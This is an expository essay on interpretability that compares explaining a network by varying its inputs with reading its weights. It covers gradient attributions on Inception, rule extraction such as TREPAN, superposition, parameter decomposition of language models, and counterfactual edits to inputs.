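# Understanding a neural network by varying its inputs instead of reading its weights

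## The proposal to question a network instead of reading it

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does its task well. To find out why a network gave a particular answer, a researcher can study the weights, or can leave them unchanged, run the network on altered versions of the input, and see how the answer changes. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) argued briefly for the second approach, and their first example is a photograph of a camera.

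The network was Inception, an image classifier with 22 layers that sorts pictures into 1,000 classes. It gave the photograph the label "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938, where 1 is the maximum. The three researchers, all at Google, wanted to know which pixels had produced that score. They began with a standard tool, the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes when a pixel changes very slightly. They then displayed the photograph with each pixel's brightness in proportion to its gradient. Most of the bright pixels lay to the left of the camera or above it, although one would expect them to be on the camera, or perhaps on the lens cap.

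Either Inception relied on those patches of background, or the gradient is a poor measure of importance. The gradient map could not be used to tell which, so the researchers blacked out the areas to the left of the camera and above it, and ran the network again. The label stayed the same and the score rose slightly, to 0.9966. When they computed gradients for the blacked-out picture, most of the high values still fell outside the camera. They concluded that the gradient was a poor measure of importance.

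The blacked-out picture is a counterfactual input, an altered version of the original input run through the same network. A query is one run of the network on a chosen input, with the output recorded. Here a single query showed that the high score did not depend on what was in the background. It tells us less about the first explanation as worded, which concerned the *internal* computation, because Inception's layers may do a lot of computation on the background that never affects the score.

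### Weights, activations and the gradient

Inception consists of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the sum. The most important function here is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and otherwise outputs zero. The result is the unit's activation. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations vary with the input.

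Suppose a ReLU unit has two inputs, with weights of 2 and −1, and no bias. Inputs of 3 and 1 give a sum of 5, so the unit outputs 5. The gradient for the first input is 2, because a small increase in that input raises the output by twice as much. Inputs of 1 and 4 give a sum of −2, so the unit outputs 0. The gradient is then 0, because a small change leaves the sum below zero. The first input still matters in this case, since raising it from 1 to 3 would switch the unit on, but the gradient doesn't reflect this because it measures only the effect of very small changes. Sundararajan and colleagues found a related effect, which they call saturation, in the Inception network as a whole. Near the actual photograph, the network's score barely responds to small changes, even in pixels that matter. A map that shows gradients relative to one another will still make some pixels bright, even if all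 the gradients are tiny.

From the outside, all these units add up to one mathematical function. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel, and for any given class Inception turns that list into a score between 0 and 1. Anyone who has the weights can calculate the score for any picture, but that is a long way from understanding the function. The editor who introduced Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's blog post *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* (2017) observed that working out causes in a complex system is far from obvious, even when people completely know the relation between its inputs and outputs and chance plays no part.

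### The rationale as five premises

The 2016 paper gives its reasons in a paragraph headed "Rationale". It says that examining a network as one would examine code written by a person "seems hard", because networks use distributed representations, in which many units jointly encode one feature and each unit helps to encode many. The paper holds that the reasoning built on these representations is also distributed, and calls it "convoluted". It proposes instead to run the network on several counterfactual inputs related to the original one, "hoping to trigger all the internal workings of the network". According to the paper, this should help summarise the network's effect on the original input, assuming that people can understand that input. The paper recommends using gradients because backpropagation, which calculates them by working from the output back through every layer, gives an aggregate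 view of what the units compute.

Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. People cannot read distributed computation the way they read code that a person wrote.
2. Well-chosen counterfactual inputs set going the parts of the network that matter for the original input.
3. The network's responses to counterfactual inputs are evidence about its treatment of the original input.
4. Researchers can condense the many responses into something short without losing what they set out to learn.
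5. People understand the input, so a statement about its parts means something to them.

The authors state three of these premises outright, but tentatively: reading the network "seems" hard, they are "hoping" that the counterfactual inputs trigger its workings, and the understandable input is an "assumption". The other two are implicit. The paragraph doesn't explain why responses to altered photographs should bear on the unaltered one, though the authors address this later, under the heading of faithfulness, partly with experiments and partly with what they call speculation. The word "summarize" implies the premise about condensing, which is a demanding one. A gradient for one picture has 150,528 entries, so fifty counterfactual pictures would yield more than seven million numbers, which are no easier to take in than the weights.

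The difficulty of reading weights is only a motive for querying the network, since queries would work just as well if weights were easy to read. The conclusion depends on the other four premises, and the failure of any one would weaken it differently. If the counterfactual inputs don't activate some relevant part of the network, the explanation is incomplete. If the responses to those inputs don't bear on the original image, the explanation may be accurate only for the counterfactual images.

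The phrase "all the internal workings" is also broader than the argument needs. Units that respond only to birds contribute nothing to the camera's score, so an explanation of that score can ignore them. The list above therefore refers to the parts that matter.

This method relies on more than queries, which only record outputs. It also needs gradients, which backpropagation computes by multiplying through the weights layer by layer. Queries alone could approximate a gradient, by nudging one number in the picture at a time and rerunning the network, but for Inception that would take 150,528 extra runs per picture. Backpropagation gets the same information with far less computation. Sundararajan and colleagues still describe their focus as "black-box" techniques, by which they reasonably mean that nobody has to know how the network is built or interpret any weight. This mattered to them for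 practical reasons too, because competing methods required developers to write special code for a network's internals, and they wanted a tool that a novice could use.

### Rule extraction in the 1990s

Researchers had faced the same choice two decades earlier, with far smaller networks. They wanted to turn trained networks into if-then rules that people could check, a field called rule extraction. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces the field to Gallant's work at the end of the 1980s and describes the three types of method that Andrews, Diederich and Tickle distinguished in 1995. Decompositional methods extract rules from each unit and then combine them. Pedagogical methods treat the network as opaque and look for rules that lead directly from inputs to outputs. Eclectic methods mix the two. The 2016 paper cites none of this literature, but its rationale supports the pedagogical approach.

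Reading weights works when the network is simple enough. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) gives the example of a single unit with five yes-or-no inputs, weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and a bias of −9. The unit outputs 1 when its sum is above zero. If the first two inputs are on and the fifth is off, the sum is at least 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, because neither of the remaining inputs has a negative weight. So the unit outputs 1 whenever the first two inputs are on and the fifth is off, an exact rule that anyone can work out by hand. Decompositional methods apply this sort of analysis to every unit in a larger network. For instance, Alexander and Mozer, in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, matched weights against templates that each stood for a symbolic expression, and considered putting the weights into symbolic terms crucial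 to interpreting a network.

Thrun argued in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* that translating a network into rules unit by unit works best when each unit has few connections and is either on or off. The method also needs each unit to stand for something a rule can mention. In a distributed representation, the individual hidden units, those between input and output, typically stand for no clear logical entity, so a rule about one of them explains little. Thrun rejected the suggestion that people should therefore build networks with readable units, because this would exclude most of the networks already in use and discourage the distributed representations to which many researchers credited networks' success on new examples. Thrun instead proposed analysing the relation between the inputs and outputs of the network as a whole.

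The method proves rules by contradiction. To test a rule that every input within certain ranges belongs to class C, the program assumes that some input within those ranges does not. It then gives each unit an interval in which its activation must lie. It tightens these intervals forwards from the inputs and backwards from the output using linear programming, which finds the largest and smallest values that linear constraints allow. If the constraints contradict one another, no such input exists and the rule holds. The program can fail to confirm a true rule because handling the layers separately leaves the intervals wider than necessary.

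Thrun tried this on a network that had learned, from 8,192 examples, to calculate the position of a five-jointed robot arm's tip. Some joint settings would drive the arm into the table beneath it. One extracted rule classifies a setting as safe if the second joint's angle is at most 90.5 degrees and the third's is at most 27.3, whatever the other joints do. That rule alone covers 17.1 percent of all configurations. On average, the first ten rules covered 30.2 percent of the space, but ten thousand rules covered only 84.4 percent, because the rules grew narrower near the boundary between safe and unsafe. Thrun doubted that compact and accurate rule sets would ever exist for arbitrary networks, and wrote that "neural networks are their own best description". Analyzing inputs and outputs instead of units avoided the problem of distributed representation, but the function still took many rules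 to describe.

Thrun's calculation still uses the weights, though nobody has to interpret them. Later reviewers disagree about how to classify the method. Zhou lists it as pedagogical, while El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) list it as eclectic in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*. The gradients of 2016 are also computed from the weights by a machine, while a person looks only at inputs and outputs.

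Some methods did not use the weights at all. In 1988 Saito and Nakano, whose procedure Craven describes, tested a candidate rule with two queries. Take the rule "class Y if input 1 is on and inputs 2 and 3 are off". The first query switches on only input 1, and the network should output Y. The second also switches on inputs 2 and 3, and the network should no longer output Y. If both happen, the procedure accepts the rule, even though it may be missing a condition. For example, if the network outputs Y only when input 4 is also off, neither query reveals this, because both leave input 4 off. Another problem is that n yes-or-no inputs allow 3ⁿ possible rules of this form, about 3.5 billion for 20 inputs.

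In *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1994) treated rule extraction as a learning problem instead of a search through candidate rules. The learner tries to learn the function the network computes, and it can request the network's output on any input. Two years later, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, they developed this approach into TREPAN, which was designed to use queries to grow a decision tree, a branching series of tests that assigns each input to a class.

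TREPAN first runs all the training examples through the network and labels each with the network's output, even when that output is wrong. It then grows the tree one test at a time, always at the point where the tree could improve most. It scores each point by multiplying the share of inputs that reach it by the share of those on which the tree and network disagree. A point that 10 percent of inputs reach, with 50 percent disagreement, scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it before a point that 40 percent reach with 10 percent disagreement, which scores 0.04. A test can take the form "at least two of these three conditions hold", which would otherwise need several branches.

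Queries make the lower branches trustworthy. An ordinary tree-growing program chooses its last tests from only a handful of cases, because each test divides the training examples further. In the published experiments, TREPAN used at least 1,000 inputs to choose each test. When there were too few training examples, it generated random inputs that satisfied all the conditions on the path to that point and ran the network on them. It drew each feature's values from that feature's distribution in the training data. Craven chose this over uniform sampling because a short tree cannot match the network everywhere and should match it best where real examples are likely to fall. TREPAN stopped extending a branch once it could estimate with confidence that at least 95 percent of the inputs reaching that point belonged to one class, and the whole tree was limited to 15 tests.

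Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four classification tasks: voting records from the US Congress, heart disease, and two problems in DNA analysis. On new examples, the trees gave the same class as the network between 85.7 percent of the time (for promoters, a kind of DNA sequence) and 95.9 percent (for the voting records). They averaged about 9 to 12 tests each. On one of the DNA tasks, a conventional program that learned directly from the data produced a tree with 155 tests that was slightly less accurate. Zhou argued that when the goal is to understand the network, a tree should be judged by how closely it agrees with the network, mistakes included, because a tree more accurate than its network no longer shows how the network works.

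TREPAN fits the later rationale closely in some respects. It needs only the network's outputs, so Craven and Shavlik proposed using it on other opaque systems too. It also depends on inputs that people understand, such as a patient's blood pressure, because a test on a single pixel would not explain anything. But TREPAN was designed to explain the whole function, as were nearly all the other methods in the field. Of the 81 distinct methods that El Mekkaoui and colleagues counted, 78 describe the network's overall behaviour and three explain its treatment of a single example.

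The 2016 proposal deals with one example at a time. Of the methods that Sundararajan and colleagues discuss, the closest to theirs is one by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin from the same year. It samples the network's outputs around one input and fits a simple model to them, much as TREPAN does for the entire space of inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that this method picks its counterfactual inputs somewhat arbitrarily and has to train a new model for every input it explains. Their own counterfactual inputs were dimmed copies of the original picture, with brightness rising in even steps from black to full.

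Explaining a network's output for a single input gives up a great deal, since an explanation for one photograph may not hold for the next. But it suits someone who wants to understand the output for a particular photograph. A TREPAN tree approximates the whole network, and one that matches its network on 85.7 percent of examples is wrong about the network on one example in seven, without showing which ones.

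## Distributed computation and the difficulty of reading weights

The first premise of the 2016 rationale is that people cannot read a trained network the way a programmer reads someone else's code, because the network's computation is distributed. Code usually has one variable for each thing the program keeps track of. For example, a program that controls a car's brakes might store the speed in a variable named "speed", and a programmer can find every line that uses it by searching for that word.

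*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) defines a distributed representation as one in which many units represent each entity and each unit helps represent many entities. A local representation instead uses one unit per entity. Both conditions in the definition matter, because if ten units responded only to pictures of grandmothers, the concept would occupy many units but each could still be interpreted on its own. The idea of a brain cell reserved for one's grandmother began as a joke, according to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), and the real neuron famous for responding to pictures of Jennifer Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*.

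This overlap helps networks generalize. Hinton and colleagues imagine training a network on the fact that chimpanzees like onions. Training changes many weights very slightly, and since the pattern for gorillas resembles the pattern for chimpanzees, the network also becomes more likely to infer that gorillas like onions, though nobody programmed that inference. The drawback is that each weight helps to store many facts, so it is impossible to point to where the fact about chimpanzees is stored.

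Distributed representation concerns how activations stand for concepts, while distributed computation means that many units share each step and each unit takes part in many steps. Sundararajan and colleagues moved from the first to the second with the words "just as". This is plausible because weights that act on a distributed concept have to collect it from many units, but the claim that computation is distributed is separate and needs its own evidence.

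Whether a network is distributed doesn't depend on its size. A network with two units can be distributed, while one with a million units, one for each name in a telephone directory, would be long and dull to read but not hard. Weights can also be hard to read without being secret. The researchers at Google had every weight in Inception and still thought that reading them looked hard. Weights that a company keeps private are unavailable to outsiders, which is a separate problem, though outsiders have reconstructed some small networks from queries alone.

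### Three concepts in two units

Suppose that a network has to pass on whether a picture contains fur, wheels or water, and has only two units to do it with. Their activations can be negative. The network can give each concept its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two:

| Concept in the picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fur | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Wheels | −0.97 | 0.26 |
| Water | 0.26 | −0.97 |

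Unit 1 is positive for fur and water, and unit 2 is positive for fur and wheels, so neither unit has a meaning of its own. An activation of 0.26 in unit 1 could mean that the picture is full of water or that it contains fur at about 37 percent of full strength.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) gives a formula for networks of this kind that can still decode the pair. The first step, *h* = *Wx*, turns the list of concepts *x* into the two activations *h*. The second, *x′* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*), recovers the concepts. For each concept, it multiplies the two activations by that concept's own two numbers, adds the products and a bias (zero here), and replaces a negative result with zero. For a picture of fur, the sum for fur is 0.71 × 0.71 + 0.71 × 0.71, or about 1. The sum for wheels is 0.71 × (−0.97) + 0.71 × 0.26, or about −0.5. The sum for water is the same, so both become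 zero and only fur remains.

If a picture contains both fur and wheels, the activations add up to −0.26 and 0.97, and the formula returns 0.5 for each, so it identifies the right concepts but at half strength. If all three concepts are present, the activations cancel to zero, just as if the picture contained none of them. The arrangement therefore works only when the concepts rarely occur together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed experimentally that small ReLU networks learn such arrangements in training, including triangles. Superposition means storing more features than there are units. People often confuse it with polysemanticity and distributed representation, and *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes the three. A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated concepts, while a distributed representation encodes one concept as a combination of units. Examining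 a single unit can reveal polysemanticity, and examining a single concept can reveal a distributed representation, but establishing superposition requires finding more features than units. The small network above has all three properties.

A unit in the next layer can detect fur with weights of 0.71 from unit 1 and 0.71 from unit 2. Through the first weight alone, fur raises the sum by 0.5, wheels lower it by about 0.7 and water raises it by about 0.2. That weight affects the response to all three concepts, so someone who looked at it alone would learn almost nothing. In the 1990s example that Craven worked by hand, each input to the unit had a name, so each weight had a plain meaning too.

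Yet anyone who has the table can read the fur detector, because its two weights are the two numbers for fur. The choice of coordinates obscures the weights, which are confusing when read unit by unit but simple when read in terms of directions. Real networks come without such a table, and their layers have thousands of units.

### What "unreadable" has to mean

The complaint that people cannot read weights could mean that no coordinate system gives a readable account of them. Thrun's remark that networks are their own best description comes close to this claim. The two-unit network shows that distributed computation alone does not rule out a readable account. The 2016 rationale contains no argument for the claim, and its wording, "seems hard", is much weaker.

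It could also mean that people cannot read the weights one unit at a time, and the evidence for this is good. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by 29 researchers, that networks do not naturally divide into the parts engineers build them from, such as units or whole layers. Single units respond to several kinds of feature, in brains as well as in artificial networks. However, many units in the early layers of InceptionV1, the design behind the camera example, clearly correspond to single features, such as curves at a particular angle, though many of its other units do not.

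Taking a network apart is also only the first of three steps that Sharkey and colleagues identify, followed by describing what each part does and testing the descriptions. Describing the parts can be difficult even when they are the right ones, because networks do not always solve problems as people do. One small network learned to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock, using Fourier transforms, and researchers recognised the strategy only in retrospect. Hinton and colleagues had a similar worry about networks that people wire up by hand. Someone who has chosen every connection may feel that they understand the result, but that understanding "can often be illusory" if the network's behaviour depends on the whole pattern of influences.

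The rationale requires only that, for a person who wants to know why a network gave one answer, reading the weights takes more work than running queries. It doesn't depend on either of these claims. Sundararajan and colleagues could compute their explanation by calling a standard gradient function in a loop. Whether reading the weights takes much more work than that depends on how well anyone can do it, which has changed since 2016.

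### Taking a language model's weights apart

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split up the weights of a small language model, which predicts the next word (or fragment of a word) in a text. The model has four layers and 67 million weights. Each layer has an attention stage, which carries information from earlier words to later ones, and a stage that processes each word position separately. The researchers split up only the 24 matrices between the tables that turn words into numbers and back. Those tables hold more than half of the weights.

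A weight matrix turns one list of activations into another. The researchers wrote each matrix as a sum of much simpler matrices, each of rank one:

*W* ≈ *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + *u*₃*v*₃ᵀ + …

Each part measures how far the incoming activations point in the direction *v* and adds a proportional amount of the direction *u* to the output. In the two-unit example, one part could measure the fur direction, (0.71, 0.71), even though neither unit has a meaning. A matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

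A matrix can be split like this in infinitely many ways, so the result depends on how the method chooses among them. Training pushes the parts towards four properties. They should add up to the original weights. Each input should need as few of them as possible. Removing the parts an input doesn't need, wholly or partly and in any combination, should not change the output. Each part should also be simple, so that it doesn't do two unrelated jobs.

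To enforce the demand about removal, a second network estimates an importance *g* between 0 and 1 for every part at every word position. The method then multiplies the part by

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*,

where *r* can be anything from 0 to 1. If *g* is 1, then *m* is 1 whatever *r* may be, and the part stays. If *g* is 0, the part can shrink to any fraction of its size. The method draws some values of *r* at random. For others it uses an adversary, a search procedure that looks for the values that damage the output most.

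The adversary is meant to rule out decompositions that reproduce the network's outputs without reflecting how it works. Bushnaq and colleagues describe one that has a made-up part for each training example, built to reproduce the network's output on that example. Every input would need just one part, and the reconstruction would be perfect, but the decomposition would only be a lookup table. It fails once the adversary can switch on the parts for other examples, because they interfere.

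The method ended up using 9,972 parts on the real model. On average, 205 of them matter at any one word position. Many of the parts respond to something a person can name. For instance, one responds to forms of the verb "to be" and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but".

The results also include direct evidence of distributed computation, which the 2016 paper had only asserted. An attention stage consists of several heads that work in parallel, and in this model several heads in the second layer attend to the words just before the current one. The researchers traced this behaviour to two parts, each spread across the heads, so the step has a simple two-part description even though no single head contains it. When they removed both parts' contribution, attention to recent words collapsed in every head where it had been substantial.

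### One circuit and one edit

A circuit is a set of parts that together produce a particular behaviour. One circuit the researchers studied involves the sentence "The princess lost her crown". After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Two routes through the network contribute most to this prediction. On one, parts in the first layer respond to "princess", and attention in the last layer carries the information that the subject is female to the position of "lost". When the researchers removed the last part on that route, the model's top prediction changed to "his". On the other, parts respond to "lost" as a verb and make a pronoun more likely.

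The two routes need only six parts. With those six alone, the model gives "her" a probability of 0.895, which is higher than the full model's. But when the adversary could restore any of the missing parts, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six parts are enough to produce "her", but they are not a complete explanation, because they don't suppress the other computations that would produce something else. A circuit of 150 parts for this one word in a five-word sentence held up far better, at 0.443, but the researchers did not try to understand all of it. Not every part has a single clear meaning. One on the "princess" route responds to female names and also, it seems, to scientific writing.

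Changing "princess" to "prince" gave a circuit of 160 parts, 95 of which are also in the "princess" circuit at the same positions. These shared parts include the ones that handle the verb but not the ones that carry femaleness. When the researchers ran the "princess" sentence with only the six main parts for "prince", the model predicted "his", which suggests that the male pronoun is its default. A finding like this could be hard to guess from a list of important words.

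Programmers show that they understand code by changing it, and the researchers tested their understanding of the model in the same way. They found six parts in the third layer that respond to the opening characters of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and hardly at all to the same characters elsewhere. They replaced the output direction of one of these parts with the direction that makes the letter "o" likely. After this single change, the model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

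For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained small additional matrices to have the same effect as the manual edit. With 10 training examples, these matrices damaged the text around the emoticons less than the manual edit did, but damaged other text more. With 947 examples, they did less damage than the manual edit in both places. The researchers admit that they chose the task because the model seemed to have a few parts just for emoticons. Even so, they understood part of a weight matrix well enough to rewrite it by hand, which is evidence against the idea that weights are unreadable in principle.

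The account is still rough. When the researchers kept only the parts rated as important, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after roughly a tenth of its training. The adversary does moderate harm after 20 search steps and ruins the output after 160. The circuit diagrams show how strongly one part influences another but not the function that connects them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from the diagrams.

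The decomposition also took a lot of computation. The training settings imply that the method processed about 13 billion words and word fragments. Based on the listed dimensions, the network that estimates importance has about 540 million weights, roughly eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. People still had to trace the circuits by hand. Answering one question about one output with a handful of gradients takes far less computation. Decomposition compares better when there are many questions, because it is done once and can then be used for every input, while queries have to be run again for each new example.

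### A larger model

Few people need an explanation of a model with 67 million weights, so it matters whether the approach works on larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applies a related method to Qwen-3-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights. The method ties each part of a weight matrix to a feature in the network's activations, for which researchers already had well-developed tools. It also trains the parts to reproduce the matrix's output, so the training signal doesn't have to travel back through all the later layers.

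For Qwen-3-8B, they decomposed one matrix, in the attention stage of layer 17, into 36,864 parts. To test whether the parts make sense, they showed a language model four passages that activate a given part and one that activates a different part, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It succeeded 57 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. When they ran Bushnaq and colleagues' method on the same matrix, the success rate was 22 percent.

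They also deleted parts of the matrix to change one chosen feature of the activations. The effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they deleted random parts, but random deletion is a weak baseline. Most of the effect was still on other features, since the change in the chosen feature was only 0.053 times the change in the others.

Their most complete result comes from a much smaller model, GPT-2 small, from 2019. They decomposed all 72 of its weight matrices into 442,368 parts and looked for the mechanism it uses to finish a sentence with whichever of two names has appeared only once. Researchers had already mapped this mechanism at the level of attention heads. The parts matched several known steps, such as detecting that a name has occurred before, and when they removed one pair of parts from the weights, the corresponding attention pattern largely disappeared. Some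 parts were coarser than the mechanism seems to require. For example, one represents "a word that follows a name", although the researchers had expected the particular name to matter.

By September 2026, researchers had decomposed only one matrix of the larger model, and their complete decompositions were of small models. Cao and colleagues also dropped the requirement that unneeded parts be removable in any combination, because the training terms that enforce it had mixed or harmful effects in their tests. But applying this requirement had revealed that the six-part circuit was incomplete. Their parts may be easier to label but provide weaker evidence about what the network does.

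### Several explanations that fit equally well

Even an easy and accurate way of reading weights might produce more than one explanation of a network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) investigates this in networks so small that practically every explanation can be tried. One of them, with two hidden layers of three units each, computes exclusive or, which means it outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is on.

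The researchers first searched for circuits by isolating every possible set of units and connections and running each one separately. Eighty-five of these circuits computed exclusive or without a mistake. The researchers then tried to interpret the units in each of the 85 as logic gates, such as "and" and "or", in ways that agreed with the activations. Each circuit had an average of 536 valid interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

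They also worked in the opposite direction, from the algorithm to the network. One algorithm for exclusive or checks that at least one input is on and that the two are not both on. Another checks whether the first input is on without the second, or the second without the first. To test whether the network contains an algorithm, the researchers matched the algorithm's intermediate results to groups of units. They then replaced those units' activations with values from a different input and checked whether the output changed as it would under the algorithm. This internal intervention, which changes the network's activations instead of its input, is a much tougher test than checking that the outputs agree. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with a total of 159 perfect matches in the same network.

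The problem was worse in larger networks. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the one that started from algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

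All of these networks are tiny, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models could behave differently. Their criteria are also more lenient than some, because a circuit passes if it works after everything else is removed. The six parts for "her" looked sufficient by that same test. The researchers suggest that an explanation should have to include a justification for what it omits, and the adversary is one way to enforce this.

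A stricter test rules out some ways of dividing a network into parts but does not single one out. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated their decomposition from different random starting points and compared each part with its closest counterpart in another run, on a scale where 1 means identical. Whole parts averaged 0.28, well above the 0.01 for untrained parts but far from 1. The team suspects that a network may have a range of equally good decompositions.

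Having several explanations of the same network can be harmless. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which start from different quantities and make the same predictions. If an explanation lets someone predict or alter what a network does, it may not matter that another would have worked as well. It matters more to someone who wants to know which algorithm the network actually uses, because the answer may depend on where the search started.

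Querying a network avoids the problem by answering a narrower question. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that two networks can compute the same function with very different internal structures, and they consider it a merit that their method gives both the same explanation. This is a merit when finding out which pixels mattered, but it doesn't help explain how the network used them.

The comparison with human-written code holds up better than the claim about the difficulty of reading weights. Code comes with names, comments and a division into functions that its author chose, which give readers somewhere to start even if they are misleading. Weights come with no such description, so readers have to construct one, and many different descriptions pass the existing tests. Researchers can partly do this for small models with considerable effort, so distributed computation is an obstacle to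 reading weights but no longer a good reason to think it impossible. For someone puzzled by one label on one photograph, querying the network still takes far less work, which is enough to justify varying inputs instead of reading weights. That justification is weaker for someone who has to answer for a single network over thousands of decisions, and it will weaken further if decomposing a network comes to take less work.

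## What a counterfactual input is

A counterfactual input is an altered version of an original input. It is informative only when researchers run both through the same, unchanged network and compare the outputs. If someone retrained the network between the two runs, a difference in output could come from the new weights. If the second input were an unrelated photograph, it would differ from the original in so many ways that the comparison would explain very little. Researchers also need the original's score, because the score of the blacked-out camera picture means little on its own.

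Some researchers use "counterfactual" only for inputs that change the network's answer. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, considers this too narrow, and a wider sense that includes inputs that leave the answer unchanged is more useful here too. For example, the blacked-out camera picture was informative because the network's label for it stayed the same.

### Why researchers set the input themselves

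Suppose Inception tends to give high "reflex camera" scores to photographs that contain a lens cap. Most of those photographs also contain a camera, so the scores would be high even if the network ignored lens caps, no matter how many such photographs we collected. Erasing the lens cap from one photograph and running the network again would show whether the cap affects that photograph's score, because the camera is still there.

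Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe this difference in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, using a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung holds claims that two things occur together. The middle rung holds claims that changing one thing changes another, and the top rung holds claims that the change would have had that effect in one particular case. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one.

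The middle rung matches a common account of causation in the philosophy of science. Millière and Buckner write in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* that X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while everything else in the system stays fixed. In medicine it is hard to keep everything else fixed, since a patient who has taken a drug cannot also go through the same week without it. With a network, a researcher can easily do so by copying a photograph, altering one pixel and running both versions through the same weights. If the network involves no randomness, any difference in the output comes from the edit. The comparison therefore also answers a question on the top rung, though only for that photograph.

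### Five ways to alter an input

Researchers can scale an input by multiplying all its features by the same number. For example, multiplying every pixel value by 0.2 dims a photograph to a fifth of its brightness. Sundararajan and colleagues call the multiplier α and vary it from 0 to 1, which produces a scaling path, a series of pictures from a black image to the original. The black image is the baseline, the input that represents the absence of content. Scaling also works for other numerical inputs, including the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model.

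Deleting or masking a feature removes it and keeps the rest of the input, as when the researchers blacked out the areas around the camera. Inception needs a number for every pixel, so "deleting" a pixel means setting it to a baseline value, here zero. The choice of baseline therefore affects the result. If the camera is black, deleting its pixels may barely change the picture.

Replacing a feature means giving it another possible value. For networks that take DNA sequences as input, researchers can change a single letter, as a mutation would, and measure the effect on the output. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) describe this method in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* and note that it is slow because every mutation requires a separate run of the network.

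Rewording changes the text of a prompt but keeps its meaning. A researcher might change "A man of 28 has a cough" to "A 28-year-old man is coughing". The network's answer should stay the same, so if it changes, the network is sensitive to wording.

Researchers can also start from the output they want and search for the smallest change to the input that produces it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed this as a way to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. In their example, a lender refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the explanation is that an income of £45,000 would have led to an offer. Whereas training adjusts the weights, this search adjusts the input *x′* to make the following sum small:

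λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

The first term measures how far the output is from the target *y′*, and the second measures how far the new input is from the original *x*. The program increases λ until the output is close enough to the target.

The answer depends heavily on how researchers measure distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their score on the law school entrance exam (the LSAT) and their race, which the data recorded only as black or white. They then searched for the smallest changes that would give each of five students an average prediction. When they used plain squared distance and allowed only the two recorded values for race, one student's grade average had to rise from 2.7 to 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4. Grade averages vary much less than exam scores, so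 even an absurd change in them counted as small. The researchers then divided the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies, and added up the results without squaring them. With this measure, the same student's exam score had to rise from 18.3 to 34.9, and the grade average stayed the same.

For both black students in the sample, the closest counterfactual also changed their race to white, which shows that the network's prediction depended on race. For the three white students it left race unchanged, but Wachter and colleagues warn against concluding that race made no difference to the predictions for these students. The search finds only one nearby way of reaching the target, and there may be others that involve race.

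### Edits that change more than one thing

A query shows the effect of the whole edit, which may change more than the researcher intended. In *Compared to What?* (2026), Yang, Levy and colleagues tested the language model DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions, each about a patient. The model changed its answer 14.9 percent of the time when they swapped the patient's gender, and 14.1 percent of the time when they left gender alone and reworded one sentence. The first figure alone is therefore not enough to show that the model is sensitive to gender.

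The swap did change those answers, but it also changed the wording, so the researchers could not tell whether gender or wording was responsible. Yang and colleagues call such an edit a "compound treatment" and argue that every edit to a text is one, because changing what a text says requires changing its words.

Their remedy is to compare each edit with rewordings that alter a similar share of the text. The share matters because, in one test on a smaller model, rewording 5 percent of the text changed 6 percent of answers, while rewording 60 percent changed 14 percent. They applied this comparison to an earlier study, which had reported that changes in patients' gender and in writing style affected language models' medical advice. Only 5 of 120 tests found an effect larger than that of rewording, and all five involved more colourful language, not gender. Gender may still have an effect, since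 the samples were small and a reworded medical case may differ slightly in meaning, which makes the comparison stricter.

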